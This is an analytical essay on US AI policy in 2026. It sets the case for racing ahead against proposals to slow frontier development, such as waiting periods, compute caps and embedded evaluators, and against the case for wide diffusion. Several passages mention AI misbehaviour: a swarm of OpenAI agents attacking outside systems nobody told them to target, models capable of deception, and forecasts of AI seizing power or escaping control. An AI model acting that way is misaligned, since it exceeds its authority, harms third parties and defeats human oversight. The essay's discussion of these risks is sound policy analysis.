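| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Test, with a possible delay of up to 30 days | Voluntary for developers |
| Export restrictions on Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Forbid: no access for foreign nationals | Binding, then lifted |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Test: internal checks and outside audits | None |
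| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Test and forbid; also limit the rate of progress | Not enacted |

Information and tests slow a developer down only indirectly, by taking up staff time or revealing something the company would be embarrassed to ignore. Their effect depends on who can act on the results. Suppose that NSA testers find, three weeks into a review under the June order, that a new model can break into hospital networks. They can warn the developer and hope that it waits. They can also ask Commerce for another export directive, but such directives were designed to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to a danger to American hospitals. The order gives them no intermediate option. In the same position, the European Commission could demand that the developer reduce the risk, and could restrict the model if it refused.

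A delay is most useful when somebody has work to do in the meantime. The trusted partners in the June order could use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model. The 2023 letter also gave the laboratories a task for their six months, but it could not make them do it.

The binding measures in the table all concern what a company must disclose, which risks it must manage, or who may use a finished model. A company can comply with them all and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

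## The case for moving fast

People who want AI to advance quickly are glad that these rules do not limit the pace of training. They include the Trump administration, its adviser David Sacks, much of the industry that makes chips and builds data centres, and accelerationist writers, who regard faster technological progress as a moral duty. They disagree about how much testing a model needs, but they all believe that leading in AI makes a country both richer and safer.

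In July 2025, President Trump wrote in Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), that AI will define "the future of economic growth, national security, and global competitiveness". That December, he opened his order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by saying that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security".

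The reasoning behind such statements has five steps.

| Step | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Growth pays for defence | Economic, with a result for security | Large gains in output, some of which the state spends on defence |
| The leader sets standards and sells technology that others depend on | Economic and security | A lead that lasts until foreign buyers have committed themselves |
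| Defenders need the best models first | Security | A lead over attackers, and defenders who use it in time |
| Delay costs lives and income | Economic and moral | Better models being what medicine and industry are waiting for |
| Regulators lack the knowledge to choose a speed | About government | Companies and markets choosing better |

The argument about defenders would hold even if AI added nothing to growth, and the harm from delay would matter even without rival states. The first two steps need more support, because growth makes a country safer only if the state spends the money well, and exports bring influence only while the exporter stays ahead. The argument about regulators does not by itself support moving fast, because if nobody can tell what speed is right, a fast one may be wrong too.

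### Growth, defence and exports

A larger economy yields more tax, so a government can spend more on its armed forces without taking a larger share of national income. The United States spends about 3% of its output on defence. If AI raised annual output of $30 trillion by 1%, the same share would provide an extra $9 billion a year, less than the price of one new aircraft carrier. This effect matters only if the gains are large or build up over many years.

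A better version of the argument is that a state with a thriving AI industry gets military technology without paying the full cost of developing it. Commercial customers pay for most of the chips, data centres and models that the armed forces later buy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of a directive for the military and intelligence agencies, accordingly lists Trump's measures to help the AI industry alongside the new rules for commanders.

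Exports are meant to turn a lead in technology into lasting influence. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American chips, cloud services and models would find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones. What Collingridge called entrenchment brings the exporting country income and power. The supplier earns money from every upgrade, and others adopt its technical standards.

Trump's order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program for this purpose. He told the Commerce Department to set it up within 90 days and then invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a country needs to use AI:

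- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- measures to keep the models secure;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming.

Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will own and run the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. The Commerce Department chooses the best proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The government can then support them with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. The secretary of state must also help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules, so the United States would export its approach to regulation along with the equipment.

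The companies must still obey export controls, which creates a problem for the programme. After the restrictions on Fable and Mythos, a health ministry considering an American package has to ask whether it too could lose its models at short notice. Exports are valuable for American security partly because customers can be cut off, but this also gives customers a reason to look elsewhere.

Supporters of American leadership also disagree about whom to sell chips to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have disagreed all year about China and open-source models. Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while Amodei wants to withhold the chips to keep China behind.

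### Defenders first

Attackers will eventually have models that are very good at finding flaws in software. If defenders get such models a few months earlier, they can fix many of the flaws before anyone exploits them. Supporters of speed conclude that American companies must reach each new level of ability before criminals and hostile states do. Slowing down would give up this head start, because attackers abroad would not slow down too.

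The argument supports developing models quickly, but not necessarily releasing them quickly, because defenders benefit most if they get a model before everyone else. The "trusted partners" in the June 2026 order would get this kind of early access.

Governments also want the best models for their own attacks. The White House says its March 2026 cyber strategy makes the most of American abilities for "both offensive and defensive missions". A lead in AI would help with both, but an agency that wants to use a flaw against an enemy has a reason not to tell anyone how to fix it.

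### The cost of delay

Accelerationists make the moral argument that delay kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down "will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

A simple calculation shows the appeal of moving fast. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If better AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, and the treatments arrived a year later, about 100,000 more people would die. Similarly, a technology that raised world output of about $110 trillion by 1% would be worth $1.1 trillion a year, and a year's delay would mean a one-time loss of that amount.

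The calculation assumes that a year's delay in training models causes a year's delay in treatment. That is wrong if patients are mainly waiting for clinical trials or for hospitals that can afford the drug.

It also leaves out how much the delay might improve safety. About eight billion people are alive, so 100,000 deaths is the same expected loss as a one in 80,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Anyone who thinks a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by more than that should prefer the delay. Andreessen avoids this conclusion because he thinks there is no such risk. In another essay from 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Delay does real harm, but most of the disagreement is about how large the risk is and whether waiting would reduce it.

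### Who knows the right speed

Economists have long argued that officials cannot plan an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people. Supporters of rapid AI development apply this argument to AI regulation. They say a regulator who limits progress has to weigh possible new medicines against possible accidents before any of them have occurred.

In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, Qureshi (2024) recommends that developers build models, test them and learn from what happens. He regards AI as one of the most important sources of productivity of our time and warns against restricting it too early. He thinks better evaluations, monitoring and a more resilient society would be enough to deal with the risks.

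Qureshi also argues that trying to hold AI back would be futile. He cites a 2021 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost less than $2 million four years later. Together with faster chips, this trend would eventually bring human-level AI within reach of a university laboratory. Slowing down would only leave the United States less prepared for rivals that had such systems.

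Collingridge recommended learning by trial and error when mistakes are small and easy to undo, and that is good advice. Trial and error is much less reassuring when the mistake is publishing the weights of a model that turns out to help people make pathogens. The companies don't know the right speed either. They go as fast as money, chips and competition allow, and none of these reflects the harm a model might do to people who never bought it.

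### The policies that follow

The most direct way to speed up AI development is to remove physical bottlenecks. Frontier models need enormous data centres, and Qureshi expected electricity supply to hold up progress. He suggested that the government work with energy companies to build dedicated power supplies, so that training would not strain the public grid. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reports that Trump signed an order on data centres on the same day as the export order. The data-centre order promises faster environmental reviews and the use of federal land for large projects, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

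The companies also want federal limits on state rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critical essay by a law professor, quotes what they told the White House in March 2025. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government "in exchange for" relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Their economic argument is that one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty, which matters most to small companies. A single set of rules could still be strict, but the companies mainly asked for relief. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes, which probably makes it harder to override the stricter state laws.

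Sacks has defended self-regulation more strongly than any other policy. He was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September, after Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objected that they were asking in return for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for a government approval process that would replace their liability for unsafe products.

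Sacks has a point that if the leading companies agree to slow down together, they may also keep smaller rivals out. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't, so being free to slow down may be of little use.

Sacks relies on product liability, the duty to pay people harmed by a defective product, instead of approval. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should be liable but does not see this as an argument against regulation. The EU uses both liability and regulation. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. The AI Act continues to apply.

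Liability works best for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. It works badly if a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, because the victims may never learn which model was involved. It also works badly for very large disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage and so has less reason to prevent it than society does.

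Many investors and founders like the government's approach. Those at an industry gathering in San Francisco in October were "ebullient" about it, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that companies racing for customers and investors should not be the ones to regulate the race. He was writing about Amodei, whose company was preparing to go public, but his objection applies at least as well to firms that want no slowdown, such as Nvidia, which earns more when everyone builds faster.

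### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's August 2025 essay is the most thorough critique of the security argument for moving fast. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight could. He argues that this belief holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down significantly, and getting ahead makes a country safer despite the new dangers. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

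His main evidence about leads comes from Stanford University's AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.26% higher than the best Chinese one, and by February 2025 the gap was 1.70%. It narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Software spreads quickly because researchers publish their methods and change jobs, some companies release their models' weights, and thieves steal secrets from others.

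These figures come from a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. They show that Chinese chatbots had become almost as popular with those users, but they are weak evidence of which country was ahead in hacking or weapons design. Supporters of speed reply that training costs, chip export controls and the difficulty of switching suppliers help to preserve a lead. They can also argue that a short lead is enough for some purposes. Three months is too short to make a country dependent on American technology, but it may be enough to fix a hospital's software.

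Qureshi's argument that restrictions are futile makes this problem worse for his own side. If human-level AI will soon be cheap enough for a university laboratory, the United States cannot keep it from its rivals by moving fast. Supporters can't easily argue both that nobody can stop the technology and that American leadership will last.

### How much rules slow developers down

Abiri also argues that good rules slow development only a little and can even help. In a trial of the US government's framework for managing AI risks, 67% of the companies said it had streamlined their internal reviews. But the framework is voluntary, so this result is weak evidence about rules that make companies wait. He also notes that the US drug regulator cut its median approval time from 26.6 months to 9.9 months by 2012. Even the shorter time would be a long delay for an AI company, which may release several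 models in ten months.

One of his best examples is Baidu's chatbot, which Chinese regulators held back for about six months while they completed a security assessment. This weakens the common claim that Chinese companies compete without rules, but it also shows that rules can delay a product for months.

How much regulation slows AI development depends on the rule. Requiring labels on AI-generated video, for example, would hardly affect how fast a company trains its next model, but a 90-day review before every release would. Opponents of regulation often treat rules like labeling as if they slowed development as much as a long review, while Abiri sometimes uses the small effect of such rules to defend regulation in general.

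### Weak safeguards as a security risk

Abiri's most serious criticism is that a country endangers itself by weakening its safeguards. He expects cheap propaganda and cyberattacks first, then help for people trying to make biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody can control. A state that races ahead without protection also develops dangerous abilities that its enemies may copy or steal a few months later.

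Supporters of speed can reasonably answer part of this criticism, since few of them want to drop every safeguard. The Trump administration supports DNA screening and cyber tests, and the export order requires every package to include security measures. Abiri's description therefore fits the slogans about winning the race better than it fits American policy as a whole. But these measures are mostly aimed at people misusing a model, and they would do little about a model that its own developer cannot control. The theft of weights is also a problem for supporters of speed, because a stolen model ends the lead that speed was supposed to create.

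Another objection is that a serious accident could bring much harsher rules than the ones developers are trying to avoid. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 2010 Germany decided to keep its reactors running longer. After the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, it shut down eight of them within months, and closed the last three in 2023. If something similar happened to AI, people who care about growth might wish they had accepted modest rules earlier.

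Supporters reply that strict rules would certainly do the same damage, and sooner, while the accident may never happen. Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and rules written in a panic tend to be bad. But having no rules does not prevent panic. The Commerce Department restricted Fable though no accident had happened, and it had to improvise because no regular procedure existed. A company that wants to plan its releases might prefer a short, predictable test to an improvised restriction.

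### Testing without delay

Andreessen comes close to rejecting limits altogether. His manifesto names as an enemy the precautionary principle, the idea that people should show a technology is safe before using it. Most other advocates of speed accept some testing. According to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview, Sacks would support standards for transparency and outside audits if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He opposes an industry-wide slowdown.

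The June 2026 order reflects the same preference. Trump kept the government's tests but shortened the review, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the shorter period as a sign that this version was friendlier to business. Altman's position is less clear. His company asked for relief from state rules in 2025, but in October 2026 he called the White House Accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

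Anyone who accepts testing but opposes delay has to explain what should happen when a model fails a test. Sacks would leave the decision to the company, which could hold the model back to avoid being sued. This may work when the company would bear most of the losses from an accident, but when other people would bear them, the company has a reason to release the model anyway, especially if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one.

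## The case for slowing the frontier

Most people who want to slow frontier AI conclude that limits have to bind all the leading companies at once, because a company that holds back alone may lose out to its rivals. They disagree about how strict the limits should be. Some want governments to prepare ways of slowing down in case they are needed, and others want a managed slowdown to begin now. A smaller group wants companies to stop building more powerful models altogether.

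### Preparing the option

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their employers could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

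Suppose two companies would both like to spend three more months making a model safe. Neither waits, because each fears the other will use those months to overtake it. If they had tools to check that the other was waiting, both could wait.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies also endorsed the statement.

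The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, whereas the 2023 letter had demanded an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Even someone happy with the current speed could sign, which probably helped the statement win so much support.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that usually looks for ways to speed up science and technology, tried to work out what pacing should involve. IFP calls the term "vague" and proposes its own definition. The government would work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research and into:

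- wider use of AI, by running existing models for customers and building new applications;
- research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by helping society withstand accidents and attacks.

IFP thinks AI paced in this way might still improve much faster than it does today. It also hopes clear thresholds would help opponents compromise. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever cause a dangerous acceleration gives up little by agreeing to limits that only such an acceleration would trigger.

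IFP's proposal leaves the thresholds for others to set and relies on incentives, which a company determined to win the race might ignore. IFP also raises, but does not answer, the question of how long policymakers would have to act if progress remained exponential.

For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a data centre built so outsiders can verify what its chips are doing, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if the danger never appeared. It also hopes preparation would prevent a panicked response to an accident, such as a ban on new data centres.

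### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow frontier AI development now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued for this because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage.

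By pacing, Amodei means that companies continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as the AI testing nonprofit METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
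2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some such agreements between competitors would be legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

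Evaluators come first because the other two steps need verification. No company would keep to a limit for long if it suspected its rivals were secretly breaking theirs.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Researchers wanted to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. But the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out a serious deception or cyberattack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can observe real failures and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment. The public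 would also have more time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

His argument is convincing for laboratory work on alignment, but less so for institutions. A government could set up a testing agency, draft a law or fund research on verification without first seeing a dangerous model, and all of these take years. In 2026 the employees who signed the July letter were still asking for tools that engineers and officials could have begun to develop in 2023. But a pause in 2023 would have used up political goodwill on models that turned out to be fairly harmless, and governments might have been less willing to agree to another.

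Anthropic has since given some idea of how it would use the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and in the meantime found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. These are real sacrifices, but the 18,000 repairs concern computer security. Nobody can yet count alignment problems in the same way, so it is hard to know when a company has used its extra time well enough.

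Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that a year or two would be far too short. He does not expect researchers to learn that soon, with high confidence, how to align an AI much more capable than people, even if AI helps them.

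### The five principles

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. He suggested five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and also the training or internal use of a model, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
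- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

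Parekh observes that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, would come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this idea drew less attention than the speed limit. The idea goes well beyond Trump's June order, which ruled out mandatory licensing.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He would keep companies liable for harm even when they obey the rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He therefore disagrees with Sacks, who would rely on liability instead of government approval.

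Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. Parekh reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But they proposed no waiting period or role for government, so the limits would depend on the companies' goodwill.

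### How much a wait would slow progress

The waiting period is the most specific of Amodei's proposals, so its effect is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each generation of models and can do nothing towards the next while it waits. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and slow progress by a third. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by about 43%.

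In practice the company would not stand idle. It could continue its research with the previous model, prepare data and build data centres. The more of this work it can do during the wait, the less time it loses:

| Share of normal progress made during the wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days per generation, 33% slower | 210 days, 43% slower |
| Half | 150 days, 20% slower | 165 days, 27% slower |
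| Four-fifths | 132 days, 9% slower | 138 days, 13% slower |

A wait of fixed length slows progress more as development speeds up. If AI shortened a generation from 120 days to 30, a 60-day wait with no overlap would triple the length of the cycle and slow progress by two-thirds. Amodei intends the wait to work like the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

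Overlap also weakens the effect of a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, working with the same group's modelling, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These results are very uncertain and come from closely related models, so they hardly confirm each other. Still, all the estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei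 wants.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment, and may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations before AI escapes human control and no progress during the waits, but even then the policy would gain only 84 days. Allowing for overlap, Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 37 days.

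If the rule applied only to a "significantly" better model, a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up until they triggered the rule. The waiting period would start when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so that the company could not test one version and use another. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would tempt companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

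The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he argues that a company that cannot trust a model with customers should certainly not trust it to build a successor. His rule would also stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves for long. But some models are more dangerous in public than in a laboratory. A company might control a model well and still fear that customers would use it to design a pathogen. Patel's rule would give that company a reason to release the model anyway.

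### Stronger domestic limits

The AI Futures Project published a menu of stricter measures in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when a country develops AI above a given level of capability. They call their proposals tentative, but think that the US government could impose a simple version almost immediately. They describe four options:

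1. **A temporary pause on improving frontier models.** The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to spend 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any capability research hidden there would help its rivals.
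3. **An age limit on the models that do AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a delay three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's.
4. **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

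Lifland and colleagues would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the compute shares or the age limit. They consider the risk limit the best if officials carry it out well, because it would reward a company for using a safer method even if it were less efficient. But it depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or hostile government could abuse. The example limit of 1% a month is also less strict than it looks, since it adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year.

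Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply over compute. In September Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capability research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward safety. Lifland prefers caps on compute for now. Caps are easier to enforce because auditors can count chips and hours, while nobody has a reliable way to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. However, caps don't reward a company that finds a safer way to use the same chips.

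### A halt

Others do not trust any managed slowdown. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **A light touch**, much as today. Companies race with few rules, and dangerous abilities spread to terrorists and criminals.
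- **A US national project.** The government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. It might lose control of a system it had built in a hurry, or provoke a war with a rival that feared defeat.
- **A threat of sabotage.** States hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them, which could lead to war if one side misjudged what the other was doing.
- **An off switch and a halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them to stop frontier development together.

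Barnett and Scher found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the halt. The off switch resembles the tools the July signatories requested, but Barnett and Scher already expect countries will have to use it. In November 2025 the institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order.

Barnett and Scher's conclusion depends on their belief that the present course is likely to end in catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million preventable deaths, equal to 0.75% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, a halt would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Barnett and Scher think the danger is far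 greater than that. A halt would also have to work, and a failed one might leave the least careful developers in the lead.

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might be able to seize power within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume at the slowest pace that kept the United States from falling behind. Häggström thinks that companies should stop even if their rivals do not, because anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to take every chance to delay that.

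### Regulatory capture

Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to protect itself from competition. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei would make compulsory, so a law would require fewer changes from it than from some rivals. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones.

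Several features of the plan count against this charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei also wants to keep state laws and full liability, whereas other companies asked for relief from state rules in 2025. The risk of capture would be greatest later, when an agency had to set thresholds and the leading companies employed most of the people who understood them.

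### Companies policing themselves

Karpf objected to embedded evaluators in September, just after Anthropic volunteered to admit them. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on the company they judge, and if it pays them much less, they will soon apply for jobs there.

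Amodei addressed part of this in November by asking Congress to make the use of evaluators mandatory. A law could also change how evaluators are paid. The agency that supervises national banks in the United States collects fees from them and pays its own examiners, so no bank sets its examiner's pay.

Until such a law exists, Karpf's criticism applies to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. METR has published findings of public interest, including, according to The Straits Times, that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. But METR cannot stop any of Anthropic's work, and Anthropic could end its access.

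Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attacks, the three wrote to the company's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they warn that their dismissal has left colleagues afraid to speak and weakens accountability to outsiders.

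### Warning about the race while leading it

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so they agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what to do.

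Amodei's defence is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company can spread good safety practices, because rivals copy whatever attracts the best staff and customers. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic can also set an example from second place, and that by racing for the lead it pushes others to race too.

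Amodei's proposals can still be right despite the conflict, since a company that expects to lose by slowing down alone has good reason to keep racing and to ask for a law that slows everyone. But the conflict makes Anthropic's voluntary steps less reassuring. The company chose a 14-day wait when its chief executive was recommending at least 60 days, and it can drop the experiment whenever competition becomes too strong. Anthropic gave up some of its lead by delaying training for six weeks, but Lifland's modelling suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

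### What exactly would slow down

Supporters of pacing want to slow different things. IFP would limit only the riskiest kinds of automated research, and could accept faster progress than today's. Amodei would limit how soon a new model helps build the next one, and block models whose safety has fallen behind. The AI Futures Project focuses on when AI reaches a dangerous level, whatever causes the delay.

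This vagueness did little harm in the July letter, because the signatories asked only for tools, and people who want different speeds may need the same tools. A law has to be more precise. If Congress required companies to "pace" their work without defining the term, a company could postpone one training run, continue its research and claim to have obeyed. Regulators would need to choose something they can measure, such as the compute spent on capability research or the age of the models used for it, and then check whether dangerous abilities arrived later.

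## The case for putting wide use ahead of the frontier

Some scholars, and many governments outside the United States, would put less effort into speeding up or holding back the frontier and more into diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. They think the speed at which the best models improve matters much less than people who want to race or slow down believe. They argue that a country grows stronger by using AI well in ordinary hospitals, factories and offices, and that most harm depends on who uses a model and how well prepared everyone else is.

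### Why inventing first may not be enough

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the historical argument for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He found that the largest gains from general-purpose technologies went to the countries that spread them through the most industries, even when others had made the key discoveries. Many scholars had thought that a country becomes an economic leader by dominating the newest industries.

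If a new industry that makes up 2% of an economy doubles its output, the economy grows by 2%. A technology that raises output by only 5% in industries that make up 80% of the economy adds 4%. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the IMF's magazine, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise such a technology, so broad adoption matters more than exclusive control of the latest inventions.

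One of Ding's main cases is the United States, which overtook Britain as the economic leader in the late nineteenth century. Ding traces its success largely to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. A forecast based on which country had the most advanced industry would have favored Germany, which had many of the world's best chemists at the time and whose firms made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914.

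In the first half of the nineteenth century, American gun makers developed tools that cut each type of part to a uniform shape, so that a worker could assemble a musket without filing each piece to fit. Makers of sewing machines, and later of bicycles, typewriters and cars, needed many of the same cuts, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next.

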